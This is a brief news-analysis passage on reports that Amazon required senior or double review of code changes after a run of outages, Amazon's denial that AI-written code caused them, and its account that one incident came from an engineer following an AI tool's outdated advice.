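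The Financial Times reported in March that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026). The reported reason was a series of outages, including four serious incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon denies introducing such a rule. It says that AI-written code caused none of the outages and that only one involved AI, when an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal page. A rule about reading AI-written code would not have prevented that incident. Amazon blames its own systems for letting the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

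NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a different, 90-day measure that required engineers to get two reviews and document their changes before altering any of 335 critical systems. This is compatible with Amazon's denial if the rule covered all code, not just code written by AI. Such a rule would also be a sensible way to choose which changes people should read, because a checkout outage does the same harm whether a person or an agent caused it.
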